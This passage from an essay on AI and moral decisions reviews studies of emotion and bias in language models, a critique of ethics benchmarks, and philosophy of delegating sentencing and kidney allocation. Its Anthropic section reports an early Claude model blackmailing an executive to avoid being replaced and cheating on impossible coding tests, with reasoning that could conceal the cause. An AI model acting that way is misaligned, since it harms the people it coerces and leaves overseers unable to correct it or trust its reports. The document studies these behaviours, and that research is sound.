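The legal experiments tested whether models favour sympathetic people. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) ran a smaller and more direct test of whether emotion affects models' moral judgments. They took 4,678 situations from a web forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing ones on which people tend to disagree. They used GPT-5.1 to rewrite each situation twice, once adding a positive emotion and once a negative one. For example, "buying a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting from a shelter" became the same purchase by someone "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". The rewrites used twelve emotions in all and did not explain why the person felt them.

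Seven models rated every version from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy). Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of four. In one group, a woman feels justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner. She has a good reason in two of the claims, such as that it is their anniversary, and an unreasonable one in the other two, such as that she cheated on him. They added the same emotions to all four claims and counted how often a model then rated the unreasonable pair above the reasonable pair.

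| | Average change in rating, positive emotion | Average change in rating, negative emotion | Groups reversed (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 | not tested |

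The large effects came from small models. An "8B" in a model's name means that it has eight billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which is few by current standards. A single word had little effect on GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash on average. All the models in the table already have successors, and if the pattern holds, a single word should affect those even less.

Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show the systematic shifts that models do. Their conclusion rests on four people who rated 100 situations each. On average, both kinds of emotion made these raters slightly more lenient, and their average shifts were at least as large as GPT-5.1's. The raters differed a good deal, with a negative emotion lowering one person's average by 0.26 and raising another's by 0.85. The comparison suggests that people treat a bad feeling as part of the situation rather than as a reason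 to judge the person more harshly, but establishing that would take many more raters.

It is also unclear how much of the shift is a fault. The person in the story feels the emotion, not the judge, so the model is like a juror who hears that the defendant was ashamed. That information can be relevant, because a father who cuts off his daughter's internet access out of anger has a different motive from one who does it out of compassion. Compassion raised the models' ratings more than any other positive emotion, and remorse also raised them, although it is a negative emotion. Many people would agree with both changes.

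Joy, on the other hand, is a poor reason to think better of somebody for buying a puppy. Ranking an unreasonable claim above a reasonable one is even harder to excuse, because both contained the same emotion. Llama-3.1-8B made this mistake in a fifth of the groups when the emotion was negative. People should not let that model decide who deserves what, whether or not it feels anything.

Factors other than emotion can also distort a model's moral choices. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung and colleagues compared GPT-4o and other models of that period with people on a range of dilemmas. People often judge harm caused by acting to be worse than equal harm caused by doing nothing, and the models showed this *omission bias* more strongly. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse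 their advice. A model with this tendency may say no when a man asks whether he should report his brother, and also when he asks whether he should keep quiet.

People's omission bias may come partly from the aversion that stops them pushing a stranger off a footbridge. By comparing versions of a model, Cheung and colleagues found that the models' biases probably arose instead in the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Companies train chatbots to be cautious, and a cautious answer is often to do nothing. An AI system can therefore show omission bias without having human feelings, along with another bias that people do not share.

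### Good answers to prepared questions

Cheung and colleagues measured how far the models differed from people, but agreeing with people would not have shown that the models judged well. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 papers that tested LLMs on ethical questions between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, often the majority view of a group of people. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, so there may be no single correct answer to match. Only ten papers tested instead whether a model's verdict fell within the range a reasonable person could accept.

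Their more practical objection is that the test writers have usually already picked out the morally relevant facts. Almost every test describes a situation in a few sentences and includes little else. In real life, a decider has to notice what matters among many things that do not, an ability Snoswell and colleagues call *moral sensitivity*. By their count, researchers gave the models raw, unsorted information in just one of the 69 papers, and in only three did they test whether a model could tell that it needed to know more before deciding.

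Suppose a hospital's AI system handles hundreds of messages a day, and one mentions that an elderly patient's son has started answering all the questions for her. If a test described the son's behaviour and asked whether the hospital should speak to the patient alone, most LLMs would probably answer yes. That would not show that the system would pick out the message and raise the question unprompted. The judicial experiments have the same limitation, because the researchers had already assembled the facts and the law.

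A model may also have been trained on the test cases. In 66 of the papers, the cases were fixed in advance, and many such collections are freely available online, where companies gather training text. A model may then give the accepted answer because that answer was in its training text.

A model that understands a moral question may still act badly, just as Elliot did better on tests than in life. Snoswell and colleagues describe current LLMs as having far better moral understanding than moral behaviour. They see this as an opportunity, because developers might use the understanding to train better behaviour. However, the gap is also a reason to be cautious about delegating decisions to LLMs.

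### Desperation inside Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked beyond a model's verdicts. They searched for emotion-related patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, and then changed those patterns to see what the model would do.

An LLM processes text by turning it into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passing these through many layers of calculation. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each one, in which a character felt that emotion. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations. For each emotion, they calculated:

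pattern for an emotion = average activations on its stories − average activations across all the emotions

Subtracting the overall average removes what all the stories have in common, such as having characters and a plot. The researchers also removed patterns prominent in emotionally neutral text. They call the resulting list of numbers for each emotion an *emotion vector*.

To check whether a pattern like this responds only to emotional words, the researchers wrote messages in which someone reports taking the painkiller Tylenol, changing only the number of milligrams. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" pattern became stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker. Since the wording was otherwise the same, the model's activations must have reflected what the dose meant.

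The researchers then tested whether the patterns affect what the model does. They strengthened a pattern by adding its numbers to the activations while the model was working, which they call *steering*. They first tried this on the model's preferences, which they measured by offering it pairs from a list of 64 activities and turning its choices into ratings like those of chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average. On the usual chess scale, this means the model would choose the activity about three times in four over one it had previously liked equally. Adding "hostile" lowered the rating by 303 points.

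In one test of the model's behavior, it acts as an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of scenarios like this. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made blackmail more common, and strengthening the "calm" pattern made it less common.

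Other emotions had less predictable effects. A moderate increase in "anger" led to more blackmail, but a large one led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, so it lost its leverage. Weakening the "nervous" pattern also led to more blackmail. Something like nervousness had apparently been restraining the model, as guilt and fear restrain people. Removing every trace of emotion to make a model safer might therefore remove some of its restraint too.

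The "desperate" pattern also affected programming. The researchers gave the model tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, such as adding up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The pattern grew stronger after each failed attempt and peaked as the model considered a trick that would satisfy the tests without solving the problem. The model cheated this way more often when the researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern, and less often when they strengthened the "calm" one.

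When the researchers weakened "calm", the model's written reasoning filled with outbursts in capital letters. When they strengthened "desperate", cheating rose by just as much, but the reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical, giving readers no sign that desperation was involved. This seems to weaken Moor's proposal to judge a computer by its justifications, at least for LLMs. Posner raised a similar doubt about AI judges in his lecture, saying it is unclear whether the reasons they give actually motivate their decisions.

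### Influence without feeling

The researchers call these patterns functional emotions. They do not claim that Claude feels desperate, and the experiment does not show that it does. Their explanation involves no feeling. A model that learns to predict human writing has to learn that desperate people make different choices from calm ones. Its developers then train it to play the character of a helpful assistant, but they cannot specify what that character should do in every situation. Where the training gives no guidance, the model may fall back on what it has learned about how people behave.

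The patterns also differ from human emotion. They mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the passage the model is reading or writing, including the emotions of characters in a story. The researchers found no lasting mood in the model's activity, whereas a judge in Louisiana could stay disappointed about football for a week.

In one way, though, this is a better test of whether an emotional state affects conduct than any psychologists can run on people, because the Anthropic researchers left the emails exactly as they were and changed only the state of the model reading them. But steering is artificial, and turning up the "desperate" pattern may have a larger effect than the pattern has in ordinary use. The blackmail also came from an early version that Anthropic did not release, and the company says the released model rarely behaves this way.

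Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it has an interest in how people see its models. Outsiders cannot repeat the work because they lack the necessary access to the inside of Sonnet 4.5. The findings are not very flattering, which makes them slightly more credible, but they concern one model from one company. Researchers could look for the same patterns in models that anyone can download.

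If the findings hold up, they undermine the argument from emotional hijacking, which assumes that only a felt emotion can divert anyone from acting morally. The pattern for desperation made Sonnet 4.5 more likely to blackmail someone, though the model may have felt nothing. Llama-3.1-8B reversed some of its judgements because of an emotional word, and it presumably feels nothing either.

Arkin's plan for robots that have something like guilt but no fear is also harder to carry out with an LLM. Arkin could choose which responses to build, but nobody at Anthropic set out to build desperation into Claude, which seems to have acquired it from human writing. Later training strengthened the "gloomy" and "reflective" patterns and weakened the "exasperated" one, so developers have some control. But a hospital that wanted a calm machine to allocate its ventilators could not assume it was getting one,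 and would have to test how the machine behaved when the ward was full and time was running out.

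## Should some decisions stay human even if a machine decides as well?

Suppose a hospital tests its machine on full wards and finds that it still decides well, and a court finds that its machine's sentences are as good as a judge's. Most of the objections so far would no longer apply, because they concern how well machines decide. Moor thought people should evaluate delegation by its results, so he would have little reason left to keep the judge. Several other philosophers think there would still be a reason to keep a human in that role.

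The meaning of "as good as" is not obvious here. If two sentences can be on a par, as Kozlovski thinks two careers can, two excellent judges may disagree without either being wrong, and a machine cannot match them both. It can still avoid sentences that no good judge would give, such as ten years for stealing a bicycle. So call a sentence a mistake if a panel of the best judges, given unlimited time, would find it indefensible, and suppose that the judges of an ordinary court make 30 mistakes in every 1,000 cases.

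If the judge and the machine each make 30 mistakes, the reason for preferring the judge has to be something other than results. If the machine makes fewer, people have to ask how many extra mistakes that reason justifies. The second case is more realistic, because a machine that matched the best judges would make fewer mistakes than the judge most defendants get.

### Somebody to blame

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. If a candle burns a house down in ordinary use, the owner is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. This way of assigning responsibility does not work for a machine that keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive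 waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and it can only learn by making some errors. Matthias calls it a *responsibility gap* when nobody had enough control over a machine's action to take responsibility for it.

His more serious example is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in places with no senior pathologist. An expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the program is needed only where no expert is available.

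Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed what would normally be a war crime. Its designers built it to choose for itself, the commanding officer did not control its choice, and punishing a machine is impossible. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes Sparrow's point that blaming the officer would sometimes mean holding him entirely responsible for actions he had no control over. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

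Others think there are people to hold responsible. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, divides responsibility along the military chain of command, and Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, thinks our existing moral understanding of war is enough to decide whom to blame. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", by which a person of high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. A chief justice could sign one for a sentencing machine. Even without control over each sentence, she would control whether the court used the machine and how carefully the court tested it.

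The philosopher Daniel Tigard denied in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that machines create a responsibility gap. Holding someone responsible can mean demanding an explanation, criticising their values or imposing a penalty. When a machine does harm, people can still demand an explanation from those who built or bought it, and can correct or restrict the machine itself. This seems a good answer to the executive in the tower, who can ask the building's managers to explain themselves and perhaps to pay. It is less satisfying after a massacre, when people want to punish somebody who deserves it.

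Human mistakes can also leave gaps in responsibility. A judge who believes a very convincing liar may not deserve any blame for sentencing a man far too harshly. Matthias himself mentions a technician who loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher argued that a responsibility gap can be welcome when a choice leaves a moral remainder whatever anyone does, because a machine could spare somebody the guilt. The danger is that officials would welcome the gap for worse reasons, as when a minister who had refused to buy more ventilators wants families to blame a machine instead.

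The wish for somebody to blame could justify only a very small loss of accuracy. If the machine makes 29 mistakes and the judges make 30, a court that keeps its judges only to have someone to blame accepts one extra wrong sentence. The victims of a mistake need release and compensation, and a public fund can compensate them even if nobody is to blame. Fear of blame may make judges more careful, but the figure of 30 already includes that benefit.

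### Writing the rules and applying them

In *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, Alrawashdeh (2023) uses responsibility to separate decisions that computers may make from those they may not. A sport's governing body makes *original* decisions when it writes the rules, and a referee makes *derivative* decisions when he applies them. Responsibility for a derivative decision often lies with whoever made the original one. In her example, a nurse in an emergency department follows hospital guidelines that rate young women as low risk for heart problems. He puts a young woman with chest pain far down the queue, and she has a heart attack while she waits. The people who wrote the guidelines are responsible if the guidelines were bad, but perhaps nobody is if they were as good as guidelines can be.

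Replacing the nurse with a machine would change none of this. But if a machine had written the guidelines, the woman would have nobody to resent. Alrawashdeh thinks accusing a computer of wronging you is almost as absurd as accusing a heart attack of violating your right to life. She adds that it can help victims to look a wrongdoer in the eye and tell him what he did. So she would let computers make derivative decisions, provided a person accepts responsibility, and reserve original decisions for moral agents.

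Alrawashdeh counts judges' decisions as derivative, so she could accept a sentencing machine. But a judge who gives Dana less than the minimum because lawmakers never foresaw a case like hers is partly writing the rule. Alrawashdeh admits that many decisions mix the two kinds. The ventilator program that learned from doctors' past choices is even harder to classify, because it applies priorities that nobody set.

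Keeping a purely original decision with humans seldom sacrifices accuracy. When a country decides how much to spend on the old and the young, auditors cannot count its mistakes the way they can count the patients a guideline failed. For derivative decisions, Alrawashdeh gives no reason to refuse a machine that is even slightly better than a person.

### Bearing the moral weight

The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), thinks that something is missing even when a machine's decision is right and there is nobody to blame. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

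1. Judges and doctors have duties to the particular people whose cases they decide.
2. One of these duties is *recognition respect*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people deserve simply as human moral agents.
3. When a decision will change someone's life, recognition respect requires a person who appreciates what it means for that life to endorse the decision and take responsibility for it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
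4. AI systems cannot do this, because they lack self-consciousness and do not share human vulnerability.
5. So a court that leaves a life sentence to a machine fails to respect the defendant, even if human experts agree with the sentence.

A judge who only reads out the machine's sentence fails in the same way, because he has not made the judgement his own. Susienka grants that a machine which sentenced everybody would treat them all the same, but argues that no other person would have seen any of them as a human being of equal worth.

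She also objects that a machine judges people by statistics, such as how others from the same postcode behaved, when they deserve to be judged on their own case. This objection is weaker, because doctors use survival rates to treat individual patients and few people think that disrespectful. A machine could also read everything in Dana's file, including the broken wrist, while a busy judge might skim it.

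The busy judge is also a problem for the main argument. A judge who gets through forty cases before lunch and remembers none of the defendants has not borne the weight of those decisions. Susienka would agree, since she thinks we should feel something when we make a life-changing decision about another person. On this view, respect requires an attentive judge, and keeping the decision human does not guarantee one. A court might show defendants more respect by letting a machine handle parking fines so that its judges had more time for the people they might send to prison.

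Susienka avoids a difficulty about war by confining her argument to people who already have duties of care to the person affected. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins note in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much whether a machine or a human kills a soldier. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* quotes the military analyst Paul Scharre, who points out that combatants have never given their enemies a right to a dignified death. Courts differ from war in this respect, because a defendant already expects the judge to listen.

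But a defendant may not want a judge. Suppose Marcus has watched judges in his town treat his brothers unfairly, and he asks for the machine because it makes fewer mistakes. The table shows how much undeserved prison time he would avoid on average by choosing the machine, assuming that each mistake adds five years to a sentence and that judges make 30 mistakes per 1,000 cases.

| Machine's mistakes per 1,000 cases | Average prison time avoided |
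|---|---|
| 30 | None |
| 29 | 2 days |
| 20 | 18 days |
| 10 | 37 days |

Nobody actually serves these averages. In the last row, for example, the machine would spare one defendant in fifty an undeserved five years in prison. But Marcus can still use them to judge how much extra prison time he would risk by choosing a human judge. Some people might accept an average of two more days for a judge who looked them in the face, but it is hard to believe that many would accept 37.

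Forcing Marcus to accept that disadvantage for the sake of his own dignity would be a strange way to respect him. Susienka would not prevent people who want AI judges from having them, and she mentions those who have suffered a pattern of biased treatment. If the respect is for the defendant's sake, he can presumably give it up, just as a patient can tell a surgeon to skip the explanation. But his choice does not settle everything, because Susienka notes that judges have duties to victims too. A woman Marcus robbed might want a person to hear her.

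### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a different objection to autonomous weapons. They argued that even if machines came to make moral decisions as well as humans do, deploying them in war would be wrong, because machines could not act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. Simpson (2024), who summarises the argument in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, considers it unsound.

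Purves and his colleagues compared the machine to two soldiers. One enlists because he hates the enemy's race, but kills only people the laws of war allow him to kill. The other is a sociopath who feels nothing about killing. Most of us would not want an army to recruit either man, even if he killed the same people a decent soldier would. If so, we care about soldiers' reasons as well as their actions, and a machine has no moral reasons.

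It is less clear why the reasons behind a decision should matter to the person it affects. A patient whose surgeon operates only for the money has the same scar and recovery as anyone else. A defendant who learned that the judge had sentenced him out of hatred would have a better complaint, even if the sentence was correct, because the hatred is an insult. But a machine would not hate him, so the example of the racist soldier shows that acting for bad reasons is objectionable, not that acting without good ones is equally objectionable. The sociopath is closer to a machine, but part of our unease about him comes from suspecting that he will not always choose the right targets.

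In a related reply, *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) points out that real soldiers do not always act for the right reasons. It argues that weapons that cannot act for the wrong reasons are preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act well.

A machine might also be able to act for moral reasons. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines a robot that believes helping a stranger is right and wants to do what is right. If it helps the stranger because of this belief and desire, Semler says, it has acted for a moral reason whether or not it feels anything. Purves and his colleagues had also argued that engineers cannot program morality because no set of rules can capture it. Semler replies that this is a problem about programming, and that a robot need not follow a moral rulebook. His argument that a robot can act on a desire to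 do right is less secure, since Véliz would deny that the robot really wants anything.

Purves and his colleagues accepted that the benefits of a machine could outweigh their objection. They considered a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians. Their objection applies to this mine and not to an ordinary one, because only the smarter mine chooses whom to kill. Yet they agreed that sparing civilians would be a moral improvement, and an ordinary mine will blow up a child. If saving a few children's lives is enough to justify the smarter mine, a court should not accept many extra mistakes to ensure that its sentences have the right motives behind them.

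### Understanding and skill

Delegating moral decisions might be bad for the people who stop making them, as well as for the people affected. The philosopher Alison Hills argued in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that there is something wrong with taking another person's word on a moral question. In her example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. She doesn't think them through, but asks a friend, who says that eating meat is wrong. The friend is reliable, so Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but she does not understand why.

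Semler lists the abilities Hills thinks this understanding requires. Eleanor would have to be able to follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She should also be able to draw the conclusion from the reasons and supply the reasons for the conclusion, both in this case and in similar ones. A judge who copied the machine's three-year sentence for Dana might know that it was right. But without understanding why, he could not tell whether Kim should get three years too, or whether it would matter if Dana had recruited her younger sister.

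Hills thought that understanding matters partly because a good person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right. That gives Eleanor a reason to work out for herself what to eat, even if she is a little more likely to get it wrong. It gives the judge much less reason to ignore a more accurate machine, because Dana would spend the extra years in prison while the judge improved his understanding. Hills's argument can therefore justify giving up a fair amount of accuracy in decisions about one's own life, but hardly any when someone else would suffer from the mistakes. People who consult a machine can also ask it to explain and learn by thinking about its reasons, as Eleanor can with her friend.

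In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor considered the long-term effects of delegating moral decisions. She compared moral skills to those of machinists, whose craft lost its value when factories automated it. People become good at moral decisions by making them, much as Aristotle thought they become brave by doing brave things. If machines make the decisions, people may lose the skill or never acquire it. Vallor did not treat this loss as inevitable, because she thought technology could also strengthen moral skills.

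This loss would eventually affect the results as well. In sentencing, the best judges define what counts as a mistake. If no human had sentenced anyone for forty years, the court would still report that its machine matched the experts, but there would be no experts left to check this.

People also need to notice when the rules are wrong. Susienka mentions the Fugitive Slave Act, under which American officials sent people who had escaped slavery back to their owners. A machine might have applied the Act without legal error, but some officials and citizens refused to obey it because they had to face what it did to the person in front of them. Susienka fears that people who stop facing the effects of their laws will stop asking whether the laws are just. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, she adds that democracies begin to break down when citizens no longer feel responsible for their society.

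Vallor's argument can justify a larger loss of accuracy than the other arguments can, partly because people can preserve the skill without making every decision. Suppose the machine makes 10 mistakes per 1,000 cases and judges make 30. Leaving all 1,000 cases to judges would add 20 mistakes. Giving judges one case in ten would add only two, since they would make three mistakes in their 100 cases and the machine would have made one. Judges could also practise on old files without harming anybody, though they might learn less when no one has to serve the sentence.

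### A right to a human decision

The philosopher John Tasioulas defended a right to a human decision in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), because people can reasonably care how others reach a decision as well as what they decide. Susienka wants such a right for at least some high-stakes cases. She would leave its limits to public deliberation, but expects it to cover decisions about people's liberty, health and relationships.

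In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq questioned the usual justifications for such a right, including people's wish to take part in the process and to receive reasons. He suggested that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better. Auditors can run a machine on thousands of files, find out whom it treats badly and adjust it, which they cannot do with a judge.

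Huq's alternative, a right to a good machine, is most convincing for forecasts. A defendant in a bail hearing gains more from an accurate estimate of his risk than from a human guess. But somebody still has to decide how much risk justifies jail, and a right to a good machine doesn't settle who makes that moral decision.

The two rights are also compatible if people can choose. A court could offer every defendant the machine, publish its record and let anyone choose a judge instead. Marcus would take the machine, while another defendant might accept a slightly higher risk so that a person would hear her. If one in ten chose a judge, the judges would also hear enough cases to keep up their skills. Poorer defendants would need good advice before choosing, and a rich court might have to pay for judges who had time to listen.

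Letting people choose a human decision-maker works best when the person who chooses also bears the risk. If a violent defendant chooses a human judge who wrongly releases him, his next victim suffers for his choice. Letting people choose works even less well when two patients need the same ventilator, because the hospital cannot let one patient choose the doctor and the other choose the machine. If the machine would save more patients, anyone who insists on a human decision is asking other people to risk their lives for it.

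## Can a moral decision be shared between people and machines?

Offering people a human decision-maker works only if a human has time to decide. Suppose a crash happens just ahead of a self-driving car, which must either brake hard, at some risk to its passengers, or swerve and perhaps hit the car alongside. Giving the wheel to a passenger who hasn't been watching the road would do little good. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, uses this case to argue that AI systems will probably end up making some moral decisions, even though there is no widely accepted mathematical theory of how to make them.

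Conitzer gives several other reasons. A website may have to decide millions of times whether to show somebody a sensitive advert, and no staff could consider each case. People also decide badly when they are tired, drunk or have a stake in the outcome. A fixed program makes corruption harder, since nobody can bribe it. A machine is also sometimes cheaper.

He does not claim that these reasons outweigh the risks. He thinks the reason for automating a decision often indicates what could go wrong. With the adverts, people can review a sample of decisions and catch a bad pattern early. But if a machine decides because people are too slow, nobody can review the decision before it takes effect, so there is no obvious limit to the harm.

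People can share a moral decision with a machine even when it must act too quickly for them to intervene. Nobody can choose for a self-driving car during a crash, but its designers or a legislature can decide months earlier how much risk it may impose on its passengers to protect others. People can set the values and let the machine apply them, or the machine can learn the values from people's judgements. A machine can also advise a person who then decides, or propose a decision for a person to approve.

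### Matching kidneys

Kidney exchanges already use the first of these arrangements. Someone who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to give one but has the wrong blood type. An exchange matches such pairs in a ring, so that each donor gives to the next pair's patient. Surgeons perform all the transplants in a ring at the same time, because otherwise a donor could back out once their own relative had a kidney. This usually limits a ring to two to four pairs.

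Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, give an example with four pairs:

| Pair | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | O |
| 2 | O | A |
| 3 | A | AB |
| 4 | O | AB |

The donor in pair 1 can give a kidney to the patient in pair 2, the donor in pair 2 to the patient in pair 3, and the donor in pair 3 to the patient in pair 1, so three patients get kidneys. Alternatively, pairs 1 and 4 can swap, which helps only two. If people have told the program to maximise the number of transplants, it must choose the three-way exchange, even if the patient in pair 4 is a young parent and the patients in pairs 2 and 3 are both over 80.

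A committee could easily compare the two options here and choose one. But the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the size of the exchange, so in a large exchange a program would have to draw up a shortlist. Conitzer points out that the program could not be sure of including the best option, or even a good one, without some way of valuing the patients. An exchange therefore needs those values before the search starts, whereas in the bail cases a program could forecast the risk and leave a judge to set the threshold afterwards.

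Committees usually supply the values as points for each possible transplant. In the United States, the points depend on factors such as whether the patient has ever donated an organ. Freedman and colleagues say that committees often choose these points in an opaque and ad hoc way, and tried to learn the values from the public instead.

### From survey answers to priorities

The researchers first asked 100 people which facts about patients a country should and should not consider when allocating kidneys. Age was the most popular suggestion, with 80 in favour and 10 against, although the question had mentioned age as an example. Health problems that people can partly control, such as those from drinking, came second, and general health came third. Most respondents rejected race, so the researchers excluded it from the facts the program could use before it learned anything.

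In a second survey, 289 people imagined having one kidney to give to one of two patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk alcohol rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. These differences make eight kinds of patient, and each person judged all 28 possible pairs.

Freedman and colleagues turned the answers into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their matches. It looks for scores that make this formula fit the answers as closely as possible:

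chance that a person chooses patient A over patient B = A's score / (A's score + B's score)

| Age | Drinking | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | Healthy | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | Healthy | 0.011 |
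| 70 | Heavy | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

According to the formula, about 81% of people would choose the patient in the top row over the one in the second, since 1 / 1.236 is 0.81. That does not mean they think the first patient's life is worth four times as much. If the exchange added up scores, one patient from the top row would outweigh seven patients, one from each of the other rows, because those seven scores total less than 0.5. Nobody in the survey had made that judgment, since they had only compared one patient with one other.

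The researchers therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their program first finds the largest number of patients who can get kidneys. Among the solutions that help that many patients, it then picks the one with the highest total score.

They tested this on simulated exchanges running for five years. About 62% of pairs found a match with or without the scores, but the scores greatly changed which pairs did. With the scores, patients from the top row found a match nearly twice as often as patients from the bottom row, whereas without them all eight kinds did about equally well. Nearly all of this change affected pairs who are hard to match because the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB, so the way ties are broken matters a great deal to a 70-year-old drinker with type O blood.

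When the researchers replaced the patients' exact scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, mostly the same patients got kidneys. People setting priorities for a kidney exchange might therefore only need to agree on an order, which is easier than agreeing on how much more one patient should count than another.

The meaning of the order is less clear. Some respondents may have ranked heavy drinkers lower because they blamed them for their illness, and others because they expected a drinker's new kidney to fail sooner. Doctors could check the second reason, since it is a forecast. Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their scores in a real exchange, partly because people who set priorities should be able to consult experts on such questions first. They would also want patients, donors and surgeons to take part, not only people paid to answer online surveys.

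### LLMs and the coin

A hospital might skip the survey and ask an LLM instead, since an LLM has learned from a vast number of human opinions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people on choices like these. The models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all have successors now.

When the two patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people. They agreed less when the patients differed in how many family members depended on them. Claude 3.5 Haiku even tended to prefer patients with fewer dependants.

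The models were also more rigid than people when several considerations conflicted. People generally gave age more weight than drinking, but sometimes chose an older patient over a young one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

People also disagreed with each other. In a set of 14 choices, 17% of their answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the eight models with reported figures. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people chose it fairly often and the models hardly ever did. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

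It isn't obvious that a machine should copy people's indecision. If a hospital faces the same choice between two kinds of patient twice, treating like cases alike seems to require the same answer both times, and Freedman's program would also give the same answer. But suppose the public favors a younger drinker over an older non-drinker by 55 to 45. A model that always picks the drinker turns that narrow majority into a rule under which the non-drinker never comes first, while a coin toss would give both a chance. At the very least, the model's output should show that the case is close, so that people can decide whether to use a fixed rule or a coin toss.

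Further training helps to some extent. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 30 choices from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more choices from each person. Training raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, from 58% to 77%. A decision tree, a much simpler program that applies a series of yes-or-no tests, reached 78%. The trained models also learned to flip coins roughly as often as people did, but mostly in the wrong cases. Over 60% of their coin flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

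### An adviser or a questioner

People who don't want a machine to decide may still want its advice. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) describe two proposals for software that would help with moral decisions. In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an artificial moral adviser that would work out what a user's stated values implied in a particular situation and recommend what to do. In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an assistant that would act more like Socrates, asking questions to make the user think more carefully.

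Suppose Priya cares about animals, likes to support local farmers, and wants to know which eggs to buy. The adviser would look up how each farm treats its hens and recommend a brand. The Socratic assistant might ask why it matters to her that a farm is local, and whether she would still buy from it if the hens lived in cages.

The adviser is more useful if Priya knows what she values and only lacks information than if she has never thought about what to do when her values conflict. In the second case, it has to either guess how she would rank them or rank them for her. An adviser that applied its user's values would also help a bigot apply his prejudices more consistently. The questioner might lead him to notice that his principles make no sense. Answering its questions would also give users some of the practice that Vallor thought they might lose by delegating, but the questioner can't help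 someone who has only ten seconds to decide.

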